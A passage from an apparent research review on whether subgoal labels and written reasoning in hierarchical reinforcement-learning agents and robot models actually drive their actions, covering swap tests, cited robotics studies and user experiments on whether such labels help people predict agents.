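The reach test is the easiest to run, but passing it proves little. A DoorKey agent that ignores its subgoals will still pass in every successful episode, because finishing the task requires picking up the key and unlocking the door. Foutter and colleagues prove more generally that a model's words and actions will always agree if the words produce the actions, but that they can also agree when something else produces the actions.

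### A swap test on DoorKey

*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes a careful swap test for robot models. At each recorded state, a program replaces a noun in the instruction and computes the action again. It keeps everything else the same, including the camera images, the robot's position and the random noise used to generate the action. The robot doesn't carry out the new action, so the comparison always starts from the same state.

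For DoorKey, a researcher could collect 100 states in which the key is on the agent's left, the door is on its right and the agent hasn't picked up the key. The program would compute the next action in each state twice, once for each subgoal. Here are invented counts for two agents:

| Agent | Subgoal it receives | Turns left, towards the key | Turns right, towards the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Go to the key | 92 | 8 |
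| A | Go to the door | 6 | 94 |
| B | Go to the key | 92 | 8 |
| B | Go to the door | 90 | 10 |

In normal use, both agents would have the subgoal "go to the key" in these states and would turn left 92 times out of 100. Someone watching could not tell them apart. Swapping the subgoal reduces A's left turns by 86 and B's by only 2, so the subgoal steers A but hardly affects B.

The same counts can also test prediction if both subgoals are equally common. For agent A, an observer who knows only where the key and door are does best by always guessing "right", which is correct in 102 of 200 cases (51%). Knowing the subgoal raises this to 186 (93%). For agent B, the observer is correct in 182 cases (91%) whether or not they know the subgoal.

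The low-level policy must have practised the new subgoal in similar states. If the agent has never received "go to the door" without the key, it may respond strangely only because the input is unfamiliar. h-DQN would suit this test well, because its low-level policy practised randomly chosen subgoals for a long period.

### What the optimality proof leaves open

A closer look at the proof by Jewett and Saisubramanian that subgoals don't cost the policy the best solution shows why a swap test is needed. It has three steps:

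1. They define an enlarged task in which each state consists of the real state $x$, the subgoal $s$ and the task $\tau$. The planner computes $s$ from $x$ and $\tau$, so each pair of $x$ and $\tau$ occurs with only one subgoal. Movement and rewards are the same as before.
2. Every policy $\pi'$ for the enlarged task has a twin for the original one, $\pi(x,\tau) = \pi'(x, \text{subgoal}(x,\tau), \tau)$. The twin works out the subgoal and then takes the same actions, so both earn the same return. If one is the best policy for its task, so is the other.
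3. The same holds with shaped rewards, since potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

This argument does not require the policy to use the subgoal $s$. A network that follows the subgoal and one that ignores it could take the same actions in every situation that arises in training. They would differ only if someone swapped the subgoal, and by the first step of the argument, the resulting combinations of situation and subgoal never occur in training. Training therefore does not specifically teach the agent to respond sensibly to a swap.

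The proof also limits the prediction test, because an observer who knows the full state, the task and the abstraction can compute the subgoal and learns nothing from being told it. Being told the subgoal can still help most users, who see only part of the state or can't run the planner in their head.

A fully trained agent will also ignore its subgoal whenever doing so earns more reward. In the DoorKey example with the overlooked gap, the planner would set the subgoal "hold a key" while the best policy went straight through the gap. The agent would still collect the shaping bonus for reaching the second room, and anyone reading the subgoal label would wrongly think it was looking for a key.

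The agents that slipped through a partly open door were a milder case. Jewett and Saisubramanian regard this flexibility as desirable, since a good controller should tolerate errors in the abstraction and even improve on its plan. They are right about performance, but the flexibility is a problem for explanation, because the label is most likely to be wrong where the person has misdescribed the task, which is where a user most needs an accurate one.

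The results for new colours in the object-delivery task are indirect evidence that the policies use the subgoal. Adding the object's position to the subgoal helped, which would not have happened if the policies ignored the subgoal. However, this compares separately trained agents rather than two subgoals given to the same agent in the same state.

The object-delivery task would allow a better test, because the same arrangement of objects can occur with different tasks. A researcher could tell the agent that its task is to deliver the red ball, give it the subgoal for the blue box, and see which object it fetches.

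### Designs that tie actions to the subgoal

Other hierarchies give the low-level policy less freedom. MAXQ limits the actions available in each subtask, and h-DQN trains the low-level policy only to reach its current subgoal. In an option-based method such as AAVI, changing the subgoal changes which policy acts. Subgoal explanations are more reliable in these systems, but the restrictions may prevent the agent from using a better solution, such as the gap in the wall.

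Another approach is to hide the overall task from the low-level policy. In *Hi Robot* (2025), the high-level model reads the user's request and writes a simpler command, which the low-level policy receives instead of the request. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, do the same with commands ranging from "reach for the carrot" to the exact point on the image where the robot should grasp. The request can then affect the robot's movements only through the command. The robot still might not obey the command, though. If there is only one object on the table, the policy could learn to grasp it regardless of the wording.

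Chen and colleagues' high-level model also writes a reason for each command. To create training examples, they showed another AI model the start of each recorded subtask and asked it why the subtask was needed. The high-level model may therefore have learned to produce plausible justifications. The command helps control the robot, but the written reason may not be why the model chose that command.

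If both levels learn together, the meaning of an instruction can also change during training, so "go to the gate" could gradually come to mean something else. Ahuja and colleagues prevented this by freezing the low-level policy after it had learned from human instructions, so the high-level policy had to use words as people had used them. They write that this makes the agent more interpretable, but they did not test that claim with a swap or with users. "Drop it" was one of the instructions that appeared more often on hard tasks, probably to correct the low-level policy when it had picked up the wrong object. A user who expected every instruction to be a step in a plan could easily misread it.

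### When the two levels don't match

An agent may be unable to reach its subgoal even when it tries to. In *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies*, Luo, Ji and colleagues (2024) use a measure that works as a graded version of the reach test. They divide the agent's distance from the subgoal at the end of a subtask by its distance at the start. A robot that starts 10 metres away and finishes 3 metres away scores 0.3, which is better than the 0.4 for a robot that goes from 5 metres to 2.

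Luo and colleagues examined simulated four-legged robots whose high-level policies had learned to set their own subgoals. One method placed subgoals far away to keep the robot moving forward. Another set subgoals that the low-level policy couldn't follow. A distant subgoal may well pass the swap test, since moving it to the left could make the robot turn left, but fail the reach test because the robot never gets there. The subgoal would then explain the robot's direction better than its destination.

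The high level can also change the subgoal too soon. In *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark for long robot tasks, between 32.6% and 43.4% of subgoals failed on average because a planner that didn't check for completion moved on too early and never returned to them. The label may then be "put the cup on the shelf" while the cup is still on the table. Checking for completion corrects this, but the robot may then get stuck on a subgoal it can't complete. The low-level policy often spent most of its time moving aimlessly or trying to reach the object, and in half of the failed episodes it completed no further subgoals after the first 28% of the time allowed.

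Sometimes a robot fails because the subgoal is bad. In *GHIL-Glue*, Hatch, Balakrishna and colleagues (2024) studied robots whose subgoals are computer-generated pictures of what the scene should look like next. In one attempt to put a pepper in a bowl, a picture no longer showed progress towards the bowl, and the robot hesitated and dropped the pepper. The researchers added a filter to reject such pictures and trained the low-level policy to cope with visual flaws in the generated pictures. Together, these changes raised successes on a real robot from 65 to 84 out of 120.

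In simulation, the robot had to complete up to five tasks in a row. The original system completed 2.94 on average. The filter alone raised this only to 2.96, the new training alone to 3.51, and both together to 3.69. Better subgoals therefore made little difference until the low-level policy could use them reliably. Human-specified subgoals don't have visual flaws of this kind, but they can still be impossible, for example when an abstraction hides which side of a locked door the agent is on.

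### Robot models that state their next subtask

None of the studies discussed here ran a swap test on a reinforcement-learning agent with human-specified subgoals. The closest evidence comes from vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Some of them, such as π0.5, first predict a subtask in words (for example, "pick up the plate") and then generate movements based on it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that describes π0.5, warns that reasoning inside a single policy doesn't necessarily create a hierarchy. These models generate their own subtasks and learn largely from recorded demonstrations, so the results may not apply to agents like h-DQN.

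In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) in effect tested whether a robot achieved the steps in its model's written plans. The plans were 100% correct on familiar tasks, and most failures happened because the robot didn't carry them out. For example, the plan might be to pick up the soup, but the robot would grasp the cream cheese. The researchers then had the model propose ten action sequences for each step, simulated the results and used a second AI model to choose a sequence that achieved the step. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks and by up to 15% on new combinations of known skills.

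Wu and colleagues call a mismatch between the plan and the outcome a lack of faithfulness, but a plan that matches the outcome might still have played no part in producing it. The plan does play a part in their selection method, because a different plan would make the program rank actions differently. However, they did not swap plans to measure how large this effect was.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, ran a swap test on DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes a short text about the scene and its next movement before every ten actions. They used ten simulated tasks that all take place in the same scene, such as turning on the stove or putting the bowl on a plate, so the image alone can't show which task the robot should do. A program replaced the names of objects in the instruction, in the model's own text or in both. Each row of the table covers 600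 episodes:

| Instruction | Text used to choose the actions | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written by the model | 97.3% |
| Correct | Written by the model, with wrong object names | 76.5% |
| Wrong | Written by the model from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Written by the model from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows use the same wrong instructions and the same starting positions. Supplying the correct text raised success by 47.8 percentage points, and success rose on all ten tasks. This is strong evidence that the text affects what this model does. But success was still 38 points below normal, and Trinh and colleagues had predicted a shortfall of only 5 to 15 points. The instruction probably also affects the actions directly, not just through the text. Part of the shortfall may come from the conflict between the two texts or from the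 way the program inserted the replacement.

The size of the effect depends on how much the scene reveals about the task. On three other sets of tasks, where the scene or a standard goal largely determines what the robot should do, wrong object names in the text reduced success by only 3 to 6 points. Ordinary DoorKey is more like these tasks. It has one key and one door, so the next step can be predicted from whether the agent has the key, and a swap test might show that the subgoal has little effect. The subgoal would have more influence on behaviour in the puzzle with two keys and two doors.

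Models also differ in which text they follow. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment in which another robot model, GraspVLA, was given an instruction for one task and reasoning for a different one. It completed the task in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and the task in the instruction in none. Trinh and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zawalski and colleagues in which a robot's reasoning was rewritten once per attempt using a person's feedback. Success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%, so editing the reasoning was a practical way to correct that model's behaviour.

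Correcting an agent's written reasoning doesn't always improve its performance. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, trained a program to steer DeepThinkVLA away from false statements as it wrote. Its statements about whether it was holding an object went from 69.3% to 90.2% correct, and its statements about what to do next went from 68.8% to 85.9%, but its success rate over 1,509 episodes was largely unchanged.

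This seems to conflict with the results of Trinh and colleagues for the same model, possibly because the two studies changed different things. Trinh and colleagues changed which object the text named, and in earlier trials this did more harm than shuffling sentences or reversing direction words. Karnik and colleagues mainly corrected the text's account of what the robot had already done and what it should do next, and only about a quarter of their episodes came from the tasks where the scene leaves the goal open. The text may therefore help this model choose an object but have much less influence on which stage of the task it carries out. If so, the object named in a label, such as "the red block", would be a more reliable guide to the robot's behaviour than the stage, such as "now picking up".

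Karnik and colleagues found a stronger connection in a driving model, Alpamayo 1.5. In one case, the car was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow, but the model was about to drive on because the light for going straight was green. When the researchers replaced its reasoning text with a correct description and a decision to stop, the car slowed down. Across 300 difficult driving scenes, steering the model towards correct reasoning reduced its collision rate by 30.4%.

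Foutter and colleagues found a looser connection between written reasoning and driving when they studied how training improves models from the same family. On 200 driving scenes, they compared versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and a person judged whether each version's text fitted the scene. The later version often predicted a better path even when its text was no better, or was worse. The written reasoning can therefore influence a particular action without explaining why the model drives better after training.

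## Do people understand an agent better when told its subgoals?

A subgoal label can be faithful and still be useless to the person reading it, so its usefulness has to be tested in experiments with people. These experiments can measure different things. Someone who sees the label "unlock the door" may like having it, get better at the task themselves, or get better at predicting what the agent will do and noticing when it goes wrong. Only the last of these shows that they understand the agent. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), for example, people watched ten-second clips of trained agents playing a game, then chose the agent's next action from three descriptions or answered "I don't know". They rated their trust in the agents separately.

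The experiments described here used planners, hand-programmed robots and flat learners. None used a hierarchical agent that had learned to reach subgoals chosen by a person, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents like h-DQN.

### Subgoals as advice in a cooking game

Das, Kim and Chernova (2022), in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, had 105 people run a restaurant kitchen in a computer game. Each player moved a chef between five stations to prepare several meals with different deadlines. An adviser called Manager Molly suggested the next step in one of three forms:

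| Form of advice | Example |
|---|---|
| Action alone | Chop the tomato |
| Causal chain | Chop the tomato for the salad, the pasta or the veggie burger |
| Action with subgoal | Chop the tomato for the salad |

The causal chain lists everything the action makes possible, while the subgoal is the one meal that the action is for.

For each form of advice, one group of 15 people had a perfect adviser and another had an adviser that was right about 85% of the time. A program created each bad suggestion by replacing the correct step with a random step for a later meal. A seventh group of 15 had no advice. After a tutorial and a practice game, everyone played two games with their group's kind of advice, then a final game with new recipes and no advice. The researchers warned players that the advice might be flawed and asked them to look out for bad suggestions.

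All three groups with the flawed adviser followed its good suggestions at similarly high rates. The group that saw subgoals avoided more of the bad suggestions than the other two, but the difference was significant in only one of the two games. The labels probably helped players spot the mistakes. If the salad is due first and the adviser suggests chopping a tomato for the veggie burger, the player can see that the step is out of order. But every bad suggestion in the experiment was of this kind, and a label wouldn't help players notice a step that serves the right meal inefficiently.

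Das and colleagues also measured task cost, the total lateness of the meals. With the perfect adviser, people who saw subgoals had the lowest cost in both games, significantly lower than people without advice. They probably did better because they followed the advice more often, since the perfect adviser recommended the same kind of steps whichever form the advice took, and anyone who followed every suggestion would have delivered every meal on time. Longer advice did not necessarily lower the cost. Among the groups given explanations, the one that received causal chains from the flawed adviser had the highest cost in both games.

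In the final game, which everyone played without advice, the two groups that had previously seen subgoals had the lowest costs. Das and colleagues report two significant differences, both in comparison with the group that had received flawed advice without explanations. They report none in comparison with players who had never had an adviser, so it isn't clear that seeing subgoals taught players more than ordinary practice did.

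Another 20 people watched 25 short clips of the game and chose the form of advice that best helped them understand the chef's next action. They chose subgoals significantly more often than causal chains, and causal chains significantly more often than the action alone.

The experiment is good evidence that subgoals can help novices use advice, but the adviser was a planning program, so there was no learned policy to explain. The researchers defined the subgoals in advance, one for each meal, and a second program matched each action to a meal after the planner had chosen it. With 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed moderate differences. The players did the task themselves and never had to predict what the adviser would suggest next, so the results don't show how well they understood the adviser.

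### When is a subgoal enough?

Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots*, used a trained flat agent in a puzzle much like DoorKey. A program found the agent's subgoals after training. For each state on the agent's route, the program simulated some random actions and then let the trained policy take over. If the agent usually had to return to that state before it could reach the goal, the program treated it as important. This method identified getting the key, passing through the door and reaching the goal as subgoals, much as a person would have done.

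Sixty people then judged explanations of the agent's route. They could see only the 3×3 block of squares in front of the agent and didn't know where the key and door were. Each explanation showed the whole route, only the subgoals, or steps picked at random from the route. People rated from 1 to 5 how well they could predict the route, how succinct the explanation was and how good it was overall.

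Subgoals scored higher than random steps on all three questions and were rated more succinct than the whole route. But they scored only 3.38 for predicting the route, apparently because many people wanted more detail. When people gave a high rating for prediction, explanations they found succinct averaged 4.07 overall and the others 3.23. When they gave a low rating, succinctness made no significant difference. Sakai and colleagues conclude that subgoals are enough for users who don't need the details, while users who want to understand the whole process should see the whole route. This is a reasonable reading of the ratings, although the researchers didn't sort people by what they wanted to know.

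In a second test, the explanation had to give the reason for the agent's next action. People saw either all the subgoals they were missing or only the first. Both versions scored above 4 for understanding the reason. Overall ratings varied more with only one subgoal. Some people were content to know that the agent needed the key, and others wanted to know what it would do after that.

These are all ratings, and nobody had to draw the route, so the study measured whether people felt able to predict the agent, not whether they could. The researchers had also told everyone beforehand that the agent must pick up the key and go through the door. Since people already knew the order of the subgoals, the pictures helped mainly by showing where the key and door were, and the words "get the key" would have added very little.

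A label that repeats what the user already knows did badly in another study of ratings. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, described surprising actions by a kitchen robot to 33 people. In one scenario, the user asks the robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher, but it goes to the dishwasher first and leaves the cups where they are. People rated the usefulness of six explanations for each action:

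| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|
| The action | 1.53 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 |
| All of the robot's current intentions | 3.34 |
| All of its current beliefs | 3.88 |
| The key facts behind the action, plus a redundant action | 4.06 |
| The key facts behind the action | 4.38 |

The user in this scenario gave the robot its goal, so naming the goal explains nothing. They need a fact they don't have, such as that the robot can't open the dishwasher with its hands full. A subgoal like "open the dishwasher" is more specific than the high-level goal and might have scored better, but it would still leave out that fact. People found only moderate use in a list of all the robot's intentions, which is roughly like a display of MAXQ's stack of subtasks. They also didn't always want an explanation. The odds that someone wanted one rose by a factor of 3.3 with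 each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale.

The robots in this study are belief-desire-intention agents. A designer writes out their goals and plans, and the robot chooses among them according to what it believes. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) uses a similar agent to show why a subgoal may be the wrong answer to a question. The agent wants coffee and fetches its own staff card to use the kitchen. When asked why, it gives six reasons, including that it wants kitchen coffee and that Ann, who has a coffee machine, is not in her office. When asked why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, it gives only two of those reasons, that it has a card and that it prefers to use its own. The program drops the subgoal "get kitchen coffee" because either card would have achieved it.

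Winikoff also tested these explanations on people and found some evidence that they preferred the shorter answers that compare two actions, and that these answers increased trust, the feeling of understanding and confidence that the system was correct. But explanations had no clear benefit over no explanation, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. A designer therefore can't assume that adding a subgoal label is harmless.

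### Predicting and checking the agent

*Are We On The Same Page?* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2020) came closer to testing whether people can predict what an agent will do. Participants played someone trapped in an office building after an earthquake, guided by a robot. The robot explained why its plan differed from the usual way out, giving either a general reason, such as a power cut, or details, such as a locked door and a broken lift. A hierarchical reinforcement-learning method learned how much detail people preferred. After each explanation, participants chose the next action in the plan and wrote what they thought the robot intended.

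The researchers included 3 questionable actions among the robot's 36. People who received the hierarchical explanations questioned 3.2 actions on average, compared with 4.7 and 7.2 for two earlier methods that didn't group the details under general reasons. They also reported less mental effort. Fewer unnecessary questions suggest that they followed the plan better, but the averages don't show whether they questioned the right actions. The study also reports 94.4% accuracy, but this figure is how often the method's output matched people's answers (51 of 54), so it doesn't directly measure how well people predicted the robot. The general reasons were also facts about the building, such as the power cut, rather than subgoals the robot was pursuing.

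Checking an agent before it acts is harder than following one plan. A designer can write subgoals as a formal specification, a set of logical conditions that the agent's behaviour must meet. For example, a specification could require a robot to reach a flag within 20 steps and never go near an opponent. Researchers often call such specifications interpretable because each symbol has a definite meaning. In *STL* (short for signal temporal logic, the language of the specifications), Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers that made such claims. None had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

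Siu and colleagues then ran such a test with 62 people. Each person saw 30 specifications for robots playing capture the flag and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. On average they were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved all of them would have scored about 50%. The specifications were presented as formulas, English text or decision trees. People preferred English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Those familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident when wrong as when right.

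People's most common mistake was approving specifications that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped looking once they had thought of one winning plan. People can easily make the same mistake with subgoals. Few who approved "move the blocks apart" would expect the agent to knock one off the table, as Prakash and colleagues' flat agent did.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to improve people's accuracy by making them work through examples. Of their 55 participants, some had to draw routes that obeyed the specification before they answered, and some of these also got feedback on whether their routes really obeyed it. This time there were only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The results were:

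| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than chance, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. Without feedback, 34% of the routes people drew broke the specification. These tasks are harder than reading a label because people have to consider everything the agent might do. But a person who approves a robot's subgoals before it starts work has to make the same kind of judgement.

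### Trust without understanding

A label such as "unlock the door" is short and sounds like something a person would say, so it could make people feel that they understand an agent when they can't predict it any better than before. The clearest evidence of a gap between feeling and actual understanding with trained reinforcement-learning agents is from Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four flat agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. One learned to eat dots, another to eat energy pills and ghosts, a third to survive and the fourth to lose a life as fast as possible. A hundred people saw explanations of the agents' decisions and had to say which of the four goals each agent was pursuing, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

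| Explanation | Correct answers | How well people felt it helped them understand (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Summary of the rewards it expects | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting what influenced its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt that the sentence helped them almost as much as the video, but with the sentence they did little better than guessing. They were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers with the sentence, and only about 28% of those 220 were right. Confidence predicted accuracy better with the video, where 60% of very confident answers were right. People rated the summary of rewards lowest for understanding, but their accuracy with it was the second highest.

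The highlighted images were misleading. For each of the four agents, the most common answer was wrong. When people saw the sentences, they chose "survive" far more often than it was correct, and Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is doing something sensible. If so, people would easily accept a plausible subgoal label.

Other studies have found the same pattern. Towers and colleagues describe two earlier studies of reinforcement-learning agents in which people performed poorly but were highly confident. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of explainable AI experiments, which found that people often did very badly at the task even when they reported more understanding and trust.

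The sentences in the Ms. Pacman study were true, however, and they described single actions. To test the effect of a false subgoal label, people would have to predict the agent's behaviour or decide when to rely on it. Asking them to name the agent's goal wouldn't work, because if the screen displayed "eat dots", everyone would give that answer whether or not it was true. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) has a suitable measure of when people rely on an agent. People supervise a program that plays the video game Pong and choose when to take control. Taking over counts as correct if the choice of action matters in that state and the program either doesn't recognise this or would choose the wrong action. Someone who trusts the program too much will fail to take over when they should, regardless of their answers on a questionnaire.

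The cooking game included labels that were close to unfaithful. When the flawed adviser gave a bad suggestion, a program had picked the step at random, but the player read that it was "for the veggie burger". The label didn't name what had produced the suggestion, but it still helped people reject bad advice, because it was true about the recipe and showed that the step belonged to a later meal. If the adviser had said the step was for the most urgent meal, the label would have hidden the mistake, and people might well have followed the bad advice more often. Das and colleagues did not test such labels or measure trust.
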